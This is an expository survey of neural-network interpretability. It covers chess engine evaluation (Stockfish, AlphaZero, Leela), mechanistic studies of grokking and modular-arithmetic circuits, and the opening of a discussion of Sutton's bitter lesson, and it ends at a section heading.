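score = (material, White − Black) + (mobility, White − Black) + (king safety, White − Black) + …

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the terms in Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function. Material gives each piece a fixed value for each phase of the game. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on how well the king's own pawns shelter it. Other terms cover threats, space and passed pawns, which no enemy pawn can stop. Each term has a middle-game and an endgame value, and Stockfish blends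 the two according to the phase of the game.

Another hand-written evaluator of the same kind shows how such a score can be read. *Playing with "The Secret of Chess"*, a discussion on the programmers' forum TalkChess, includes its output for one position. Leaving out king safety, the middle-game values are:

| Term | White | Black | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1,200 | 1,190 | +10 |
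| Squares the pieces stand on | 71 | 120 | −49 |
| Pawns | 61 | 57 | +4 |
| Mobility | 163 | 197 | −34 |
| Outposts (secure advanced squares) | 12 | 32 | −20 |
| Imbalance (the mix of pieces) | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Two further terms for pieces | 55 | 73 | −18 |
| Sum | | | −97 |

White has slightly more material, but Black's pieces stand on better squares and can move more freely. A player who disagrees with the evaluation can point to the line that seems wrong.

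Hand-written evaluation is only partly understandable. Stockfish's developers chose the terms from their knowledge of chess but tuned the numbers on Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games between versions of the program. Often the only reason for an exact number was that it won more games. A readable score also doesn't explain a move, because the search compares the scores of a vast number of positions before choosing a move. Even the hand-written Stockfish therefore fails Lipton's standard that a person should be able to step through the whole calculation.

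### A small network takes over

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network as an alternative evaluation. According to *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, the network takes basic inputs and was trained on millions of positions scored by a moderately deep search, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without running one. A typical move changes only a few inputs, so the program can recompute only part of the network, which makes it fast enough for an ordinary processor.

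In a test of 60,000 quick games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the points, or a lead of about 93 on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. In 40,000 games with more time and more processor threads, the lead was 89. The version with the network won even though, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, the network roughly halved the speed of the search. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported a larger gain for the next full release, but that version also had other tuning.

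For a while the developers kept the hand-written evaluation for positions that were nearly decided, where speed mattered more than accuracy. They removed it in July 2023. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the note accompanying the change, calls it probably the best of its class and says it made up roughly a quarter of the program's code. Three tests of 100,000 games each showed a loss of only about 2 Elo points. The developers had also hoped that the old terms might provide useful inputs for the network, but this never happened. Stockfish's documentation, as quoted on the chess site Lichess, rates the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points weaker than the current network, which means it would score about 19% against the network.

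In the TalkChess discussion *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user pointed out that the old version was still better than any human and that people could switch its terms on and off. Another called the network a "blackbox". Both are fair points. The removal fits AI researcher Richard Sutton's 2019 "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computing power eventually beat built-in human knowledge.

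### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Stockfish's network learned from the scores of a search. If that search used hand-written terms, the network indirectly learned some of the programmers' chess knowledge. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. The program plays games against itself, choosing moves with a search that uses both outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the network to match the search's choices and the final results.

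McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) investigated whether AlphaZero's network had come to represent anything like human chess concepts. Unlike networks that classify photographs or continue text, which might pick up human concepts from their data, AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The researchers used concepts from the hand-written evaluation, such as mobility, because it defined them precisely enough to test for. They added 116 concepts of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

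For each concept, they trained a probe on the activations of one layer, z₁ to z₁₆₃₈₄:

estimate = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. The training penalised large weights, so each probe relied on a small part of the network. Each probe was trained on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested on others. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always answering with the average. This was repeated for all 20 layers and for many saved versions of the network, from random starting weights to a million training steps.

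Many concepts were hard to read anywhere in the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became much easier. In the finished network, probe results typically improved over the first ten layers and then levelled off. The probes recovered Stockfish's total score well, with a result above 0.75 after ten layers.

The team also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast from these concepts. Material began to matter after 2,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility had little influence until about 32,000. After 128,000 steps, the weights that best predicted the forecast from piece counts alone were close to the textbook values, in which a knight is worth about three pawns and a queen nine. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between saved versions of the network before he saw these results, and thought it had learned piece values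 first and king safety later.

The probes scored poorly on some other concepts, most of which involved pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. McGrath and colleagues suspected that the method was at fault, because there are more pawns than any other type of piece and a probe limited to a few activations may not be able to keep track of them. The probes also revealed little about the second half of the network, and the team could not explain most of the patterns that other methods found there.

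In twelve test positions the probe erred by rating White far more highly than Stockfish's score did, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation could ignore an exchange of queens in progress, because its search would follow the exchange to the end. AlphaZero's search sometimes stopped halfway, so its network had to account for the rest of the exchange. Because the two programs divided the work differently between search and evaluation, a list of human concepts taken from Stockfish didn't quite fit AlphaZero.

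When the team retrained AlphaZero from different random weights, its concepts developed in much the same way, but its choice of openings varied. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two main replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four training runs ended up giving one reply a probability of more than 85%, and the other two favoured the other reply just as strongly. This matches Jacob's distinction between constraint and history. Any strong player seems to have to learn what a queen is worth, whereas the choice between two equally good replies can depend on chance.

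### Looking ahead without a search

A probe can show that a network contains information without showing that the network uses it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went further and interfered with the network's calculations. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, using only its network, with search switched off. The network processes each position once and proposes a move, yet has a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It might play this well by recognising patterns that usually favour a certain move, or by working out what would happen next.

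The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela works this out in advance, the square h4 should already affect its choice of the knight move.

Leela's network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, which made this easy to test. The researchers altered one detail of the board, picking changes that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker version's. Then, as Yang and colleagues later did between prompts, they transplanted activations from the altered board into the original, one square and one layer at a time. Transplanting the tenth-layer activations for the square of White's follow-up move (h4 in the example) typically had an effect large enough to lower the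 right move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most sensitive other square had an effect that would have lowered it only to about 37%.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the follow-up move to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention values in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability of the correct first move to 18% or less. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less damage. Another 22 heads follow knight moves, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. When the follow-up was a rook move, blocking the information that the rook heads carried from its destination square usually made the network's choice much worse, while blocking the heads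 for other pieces had little effect. A probe could predict the follow-up move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that Leela's network looks ahead on such puzzles and that doing so affects its choice of move. However, Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe the exact algorithm, and they deliberately chose positions where looking ahead would help. In 83% of their puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the square the first move went to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

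Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found that Leela can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and considers more than one line of play. How it does so depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that other learned preferences can override the look-ahead. Knowing that Leela looks ahead is therefore not enough to predict its move reliably.

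Lin, Jin and colleagues traced more of Leela's calculation in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They replaced the network's layers with versions in which only a few features are active at a time. This let them follow readable tactical considerations through the network and see that several ran in parallel. Litman found an attention head in the small chess network Maia-3 that suppresses aimless knight moves, a narrower result mentioned in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026).

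### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

McGrath's team could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people lacked. AlphaZero's search provides a line of play that it prefers and others that it considers worse. The team looked for a direction v in the network's activations for which

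v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ are the activations along the preferred line, z⁻ are those along a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. They kept v as sparse as possible. Such a direction might stand for something that the preferred plan builds up. They also looked for the reverse, something the plan avoids.

Most of these directions were useless or familiar. To test whether a concept could be taught, the team took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The team then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from human games could account for them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games. The second filter is reasonable, but it can't show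 that no person ever had the idea.

Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, about four per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles involving the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

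| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but almost half of the total gain came from one person. Of the 13 concepts, results improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error, a measure of how much chance might have shifted that average, of 0.12. Their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3, but an error of 0.3 would still leave the average gain clearly above zero.

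The bigger problem is that the cause of the gain is unclear. Each grandmaster saw different concepts, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The solutions may also simply have taught the players to look for strange moves. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would have helped separate these explanations. The researchers had made that comparison with the AI students, which learned much less from random positions. They call the human study a proof of concept, which seems right.

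One of the puzzles shows what the players were trying to learn. The grandmaster put a bishop directly on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king, so a few moves later White could give up a queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

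Anyone who plays chess can follow this explanation of a single position. But Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what this puzzle has in common with other puzzles for the same concept. The grandmasters may have learned to use something that nobody has put into words. This gives some support to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism about what people can understand, but it doesn't supply the short statement that a principle requires.

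### How much people still designed

People designed parts of the learned chess programs AlphaZero and Leela. They wrote the rules and the search, and chose the form of the input. Leela's network doesn't have to learn that Black's position mirrors White's, because the program presents the board from the side of the player to move. For every square, the input also lists the other squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The network then scores each move from the activations of the move's starting and destination squares, and the program rules out illegal moves.

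These choices made Leela easier to study. Jenner and colleagues looked for future moves on particular squares because Leela's designers had tied its final choice of move to squares. An equally strong network without this layout might also look ahead, but researchers would have more trouble finding where it does so.

Learned evaluation can also depend on familiar positions in a way that hand-written terms don't. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) discusses a network with 270 million parameters that plays without any search. The network reached a rating of 2750 at ordinary chess but dropped close to amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the starting order of the back-row pieces. The pieces move as before, so a programmer's formula for material or mobility would still apply. Search could mask some of this weakness, because looking a few moves ahead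 often exposes a bad evaluation.

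## Small networks whose whole algorithm was recovered, from 2021

Researchers can follow only parts of what a chess network does, but they can write down the whole procedure that some networks use for much smaller tasks. These results are the best evidence that gradient descent can find a principle people can state. The work began with an odd observation about how networks learn arithmetic.

### Grokking

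In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 7, 5 + 4 = 2, because counting past 6 starts again at 0. Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on tables of such calculations (*Grokking*, 2022, first presented in 2021). Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. Each network trained on part of a table and had to fill in the rest.

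In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. After fewer than 1,000 steps it got almost all of the training examples right, but it did no better than chance on the other half. Its accuracy on that half began to rise only at around 100,000 steps, and was almost perfect after nearly a million. They named this delayed improvement grokking.

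Smaller training sets made the wait much longer. On one task, when the network trained on between 25% and 30% of the table, removing another 1% increased the training time by 40% to 50%. On some tasks, the networks never generalised. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised, even when they had 95% of the table.

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that did modular addition, the numbers lay around a circle in the order produced by repeatedly adding 8, which hinted at what the successful networks had learned.

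### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what the circle was for. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, then examined its weights and activations.

The network turns each number into an angle. For modulus P and a whole-number frequency k, the number *a* gets the angle w*a*, where w = k × 360°/P. With P = 7 and k = 1, each number is 51.4° further round than the last, and seven steps make a full turn. Because angles repeat after a full turn, adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle for their sum modulo P. For example, 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their sum is 462.9°, which points in the same direction as 102.9°, the angle for 2.

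The network stores each angle as a point on a circle, with the cosine as its horizontal coordinate and the sine as its vertical one. To add two angles, it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(*a* + *b*)) = cos(w*a*) cos(w*b*) − sin(w*a*) sin(w*b*)

sin(w(*a* + *b*)) = sin(w*a*) cos(w*b*) + cos(w*a*) sin(w*b*)

For 5 and 4, the points are (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43), which gives

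cosine: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sine: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score:

score(*c*) = cos(w(*a* + *b*)) cos(w*c*) + sin(w(*a* + *b*)) sin(w*c*) = cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The values cos(w*c*) and sin(w*c*) don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

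One frequency would be enough if the network could calculate with perfect precision. But near misses also score well, as the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 show:

| Answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
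| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Each frequency puts the numbers around the circle in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the right answer at one frequency is further from it at another, and only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency.

The problem is worse with 113 numbers. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the wrong one about 1.4.

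### Checking the account

The weights and activations matched the trigonometry closely. At frequency 14, for example, one combination of neurons that the output layer reads was approximately

44.6 cos(w*a*) cos(w*b*) − 43.6 sin(w*a*) sin(w*b*)

which is the first identity with almost equal coefficients. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a formula that involves a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of those 433 with the formulas, and the network's loss rose by only 3%, with no effect on its accuracy.

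Then they used ablation. Removing everything from the output except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest had been mostly noise. Removing any one of the five made the network clearly worse. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the five sines and five cosines made it worse than a network that gives every answer the same probability.

They also trained four more networks from other random weights. All four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks. The account therefore passes all four tests of a principle: it takes a few lines to write down, it covers the 70% of sums that were not in the training data, the parts it identifies have the effects it predicts, and the same algorithm appears in separately trained networks. It isn't quite complete, since the single-frequency formulas fit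 79 of the neurons less well.

### Why training ends there

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could watch it develop. At many points during training, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training examples. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, this made little difference because the network was memorising. Over the next 8,000 passes, removing the frequencies did more and more harm as the network came to rely on the algorithm. Its answers to new sums were still poor during this period because the memorised material interfered with them. Accuracy on new sums jumped only afterwards, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

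*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains why the network ends up using the general algorithm instead of memorising. Once a network gets its training examples right, larger weights still reduce the error by raising the score of the right answer, while weight decay shrinks all the weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores from small weights, and over a long run training strengthens the more efficient circuit and weakens the other. A memorising circuit has to store every example, so it becomes less efficient as the training set grows, whereas a circuit that adds angles needs the same weights for a thousand sums as for ten thousand. Above some critical number of examples, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and grokking happens when it is also slower to learn.

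This explanation led to untested predictions. If a network that has already grokked continues training on too few examples, memorising becomes the more efficient method again, and the network should lose its ability to generalise. In experiments, accuracy on sums outside the training set dropped from 100% to almost zero. The drop came at the same number of examples whatever the strength of the weight decay, as the theory also implied. Near that number, the two circuits should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks in that range, and at least six ended up partly generalising, including one that settled at 83% accuracy.

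Their explanation depends on weight decay, but the famous run by Power and colleagues had none, so Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent has a similar but weaker effect, which would explain why grokking usually takes longer without weight decay. They also don't know why the general circuit develops more slowly.

Grokking alone is also poor evidence that a network has learned a readable algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace grokking to the overall size of the weights. They produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no hidden circuits. The evidence for an algorithm in the addition network comes from the weights and the ablations,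 not from the shape of its learning curve.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks always find this algorithm, which they call the clock. They trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that some used a second method. It also starts by representing the two numbers as points on a circle, but then takes the average of the points, which lies inside the circle.

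In the example modulo 7, four pairs of numbers add up to 2: 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6. At frequency 1, the four averages are in different places but all lie on one straight line through the centre. Each of the seven possible answers has its own line. To find the answer, the network only has to work out which line the average is closest to, as if the circle were a pizza cut into thin slices. The score is now

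score(*c*) = |cos(w(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(w(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped. The new first factor is the distance of the average from the centre. For 3 + 6 the two points are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their average is near the centre, where all the lines meet, and the factor is only 0.22. A pizza network should therefore be less sure of such sums, whereas a clock network should not be affected.

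Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by testing one network with only one of its circles at a time. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other. Using the three main circles together raised the share of correct sums from 33% with one circle to 91%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

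The method a network learns depends on its design. The clock method requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention heads can do because they multiply the information they carry by an attention weight. The pizza method needs only absolute values, and two ordinary neurons can compute one. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced normal attention with a fixed average, networks switched from the clock to the pizza at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched sooner.

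This weakens the claim that the task determines the principle, because both methods give perfect answers. Many networks seemed to use neither method, which is a more serious problem for the claim. By a strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks that solved the task had arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. The others placed the numbers along lines or on more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks added.

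### Two readings of the same shuffles

A harder task is to combine two shuffles of five cards. Given any two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, the order matters.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the addition algorithm to tasks such as combining shuffles. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small square table of numbers, and multiplying two such matrices combines the rotations. Mathematicians have worked out matrices, called representations, that do the same for shuffles. According to the paper, the network looks up a matrix for each of the two shuffles, multiplies them, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer.

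Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no sign that it multiplied matrices, apart from a trivial case. They think its neurons check simple facts about where cards go. Take a neuron that checks whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some middle place, and the second shuffle brings some card to place 1. If the place that card comes from is the middle place, the answer is yes. The neuron has a number for each possible place:

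| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the card from 5 to here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Second shuffle brings the card from here to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The neuron adds one number from each row, and the sum is zero only if the two places match. A positive sum activates the neuron, which means the card does not end up in place 1. ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed detects those. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles. Other neurons sort the shuffles into equal-sized groups, called cosets, in other ways.

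Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 trained networks. Reversing the signs of both inputs should change nothing, because matching numbers still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should make the network fail, and accuracy fell to 0%. Each neuron also loses information when ReLU discards negative sums, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, even though the networks had never used it in training. This change reduced the loss to less than a millionth of its previous value, an improvement that the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

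They also explained what Chughtai and colleagues had seen. If a network counts how many groups two shuffles share, its scores will correlate with those from matrix multiplication. Two careful teams had looked at almost the same numbers and described different algorithms, even though the network was tiny and mathematicians have studied the task for well over a century.

In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues narrowed the disagreement by finding structure in these networks that both teams had missed and giving a fuller description that draws on both accounts. To measure how complete it was, they turned it into a mathematical proof that a given network must reach a certain accuracy. For 45% of their networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took about a third as long as checking every pair of shuffles. The two earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee. This is a stricter standard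 than ablation, because a proof can't leave out anything that matters to the result. More than half of the networks still lacked an explanation that met it.

### A common account?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method, which resembles using the Chinese remainder theorem to identify a number from several remainders. A single frequency narrows the answer down. At frequency 14, answers that differ by 8 look almost the same, so a high score leaves about one number in eight as a candidate. Another frequency leaves a different set of candidates, and with enough frequencies only one number belongs to every set. Each neuron responds to one such approximate set, much like the card neurons. The theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm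 of the modulus, which fits the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found for modulus 113.

Whether this means all the networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm. Insertion sort and bubble sort also share a description, since both compare cards and move them until none are out of order. The shared account of addition covers more networks than either the clock or the pizza does, but predicting whether a particular network will do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle still requires knowing which version it uses.

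The trigonometry also appears in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined an image generator that receives two numbers as pictures and draws their sum. The generator also grokked and combined wave-like features using the same identities.

### Which solution training selects

Some theorems explain why waves appear. Researchers have proved that, for one kind of network, the wave solution has the largest possible margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one for a given size of weights. The sums in the table for 5 + 4 illustrate why. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores the same amount below the right one. In a separate result, Giovanni Marchetti and colleagues proved that if shifting the input never changes a network's output, its weights must take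 the form of waves or, for tasks like the shuffles, of their matrix equivalents. The proof covers only networks whose function largely determines their weights. The mathematician Lionel Levine describes the result in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a survey of open problems.

These theorems don't predict which frequencies or matrices a particular network will use. Levine writes that researchers still discover this only after training, and he lists calculating the odds of each outcome from the network's width and the strength of its weight decay as an open problem. A general theory of training may not help either. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, but they expect it to describe mainly coarse statistics, as physics describes a gas without following each molecule.

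Another of Levine's problems bears closely on whether trained networks have to be understandable. Some exact solutions to modular addition have much more room around them than others, meaning that their weights can be changed in more ways with nearly the same results. A line of theory holds that learning favours the solutions with the most room, a refined version of simplicity bias. Levine asks whether those solutions always use one frequency per neuron. If so, at least on this task, a purely geometric kind of simplicity would guarantee a mechanism that people can understand. A counterexample would show that a solution can be simple in this sense without having such a mechanism. The question is open even for addition modulo 5 with nine neurons.

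### Three tasks in one set of weights

Each of these networks did one task. Xu (2025), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, trained transformers to do three at once: addition, multiplication and the sum of two squares, all modulo 97. The tasks shared every layer except the last.

The three calculations were separate in one sense. For each task, Xu removed the ten directions that most affected its error. Removing those for addition lowered accuracy on addition by 10 to 35 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other two tasks by at most one point.

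The weight matrices showed no such separation, and every matrix contributed to all three tasks. Xu also tried a standard way to compress the matrices, keeping only the largest components of how each had changed during training. In the smaller networks, half of the components made up most of the size of the change, but keeping only those reduced accuracy to between 3% and 87%, depending on the network and the weight decay. Small components that look like noise in one matrix evidently matter in combination with others.

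Xu describes the tasks as separate in the activations but entangled in the weights. According to the paper, the ablation removed directions from the full list of weights, so it may be more accurate to say that the tasks separate along directions that run through all the matrices, but not within any single matrix. Either way, someone who reads a network one matrix at a time could miss three tidy algorithms. Xu also rebuilt the networks almost perfectly from about five directions taken from the path of the weights during training. That path ends at the finished weights, which makes the result less surprising.

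### Geometry predicted in advance

Nanda and colleagues recognised the waves after the network had learned them. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues instead calculated what pattern a network's activations should form, and then looked for it.

Shai and colleagues started from what any good predictor has to keep track of. Suppose somebody picks either a fair coin or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and keeps tossing it. An observer who at first considers both coins equally likely should put the chance that it is the biased coin at 64% after one head and 76% after two. This belief sums up everything in the past tosses that helps to predict the next one. Instead of two coins, the researchers used a source of symbols with three hidden states, and the state could change after every symbol. A belief then consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle.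 Each new symbol moves the point by a known rule, and the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

They trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol and then fitted a linear probe from its activations to the triangle. The probe's output showed the fractal, which was absent at the start of training and became sharper as training went on. They also tried a source in which some beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later symbols. The network still represented these beliefs differently, though the probe could recover them well only from several layers together.

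Such a detailed pattern would be hard to find by chance, and the researchers could not have adjusted the theory to fit the network. But a probe has the same limits here as in the chess networks, and the theory predicts what a network should represent, not how it computes it. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues, including Shai, explained part of this computation. They showed that attention heads approximate the belief updates, handling all the earlier symbols in parallel, and they predicted the attention patterns in detail. Both studies depend on knowing exactly what process produced the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

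### Knowing the right mathematics

Researchers could understand the addition network partly because they already knew Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves of different frequencies. Mathematicians have used it for two centuries. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay in defence of mathematical research, argues that people usually miss this lesson. To readers who could not recognise Fourier structure, the same weights would have looked like noise.

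Modular multiplication is a good example. Networks grok it too, but earlier researchers who looked for waves found all frequencies mixed together, and it seemed that the networks used a different and less readable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the researchers had been listing the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
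|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Multiplication modulo 7 can be done by adding exponents. Dividing 3⁵ by 7 leaves 5, and dividing 3⁴ by 7 leaves 4, so to multiply 5 by 4, one can add the exponents, 5 + 4 = 9. The remainders repeat every six steps, so 9 counts as 3, and 3³ = 27 leaves 6. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 5 × 4 = 20, which is 6 more than 14. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons fall into clear groups, as they do for addition. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks are the same to a network that receives only arbitrary symbols.

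Park's point is right about these networks, but it doesn't mean that people can understand only algorithms they already know. Nobody had described the pizza method before Zhong and colleagues found it, and it takes a few minutes to learn. The circuits in the card-shuffling networks surprised Stander and colleagues, who still explained them with ordinary group theory. In both cases the researchers had chosen a task whose mathematics was well understood, and had to discover how the network used it. Someone studying a language model can't choose such a task.

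## The dispute over whether capable AI could have been built legibly, from 2019

Since 2019, researchers have argued about whether people could have built AI that was as capable as trained networks but that they could also understand. People already had written methods for some of the tasks that networks have learned, such as adding numbers and working out the combined effect of two shuffles. Nobody has a written method for recognising a face or holding a conversation, and trained networks do both better than any program written by hand. Most of the argument took place in essays and forum threads, with few experiments. Researchers have since studied the inner workings of many networks, and their results bear on several of the claims.

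### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) described a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helped at first and satisfied the researchers, but progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from search or learning with far more computing power. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and simple shapes.

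Sutton also concluded, more strongly, that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wrote that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and should build in only the methods that can discover such things.

Sutton's history doesn't establish this. It shows that people failed to write down what a capable system needs to know, but a system might still learn something that has a short description, as the addition network did. The chess example is also weak evidence about legibility. By Sutton's account, learning played no big role in the program that won in 1997, so it contained little learned material to decipher.

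Sutton also accepts that modern vision networks keep some human design, including convolution, the simple idea of repeating the same calculation at every position in an image. The practical question is therefore how much structure people can specify before it starts to hold a system back.

### Principles in the training method

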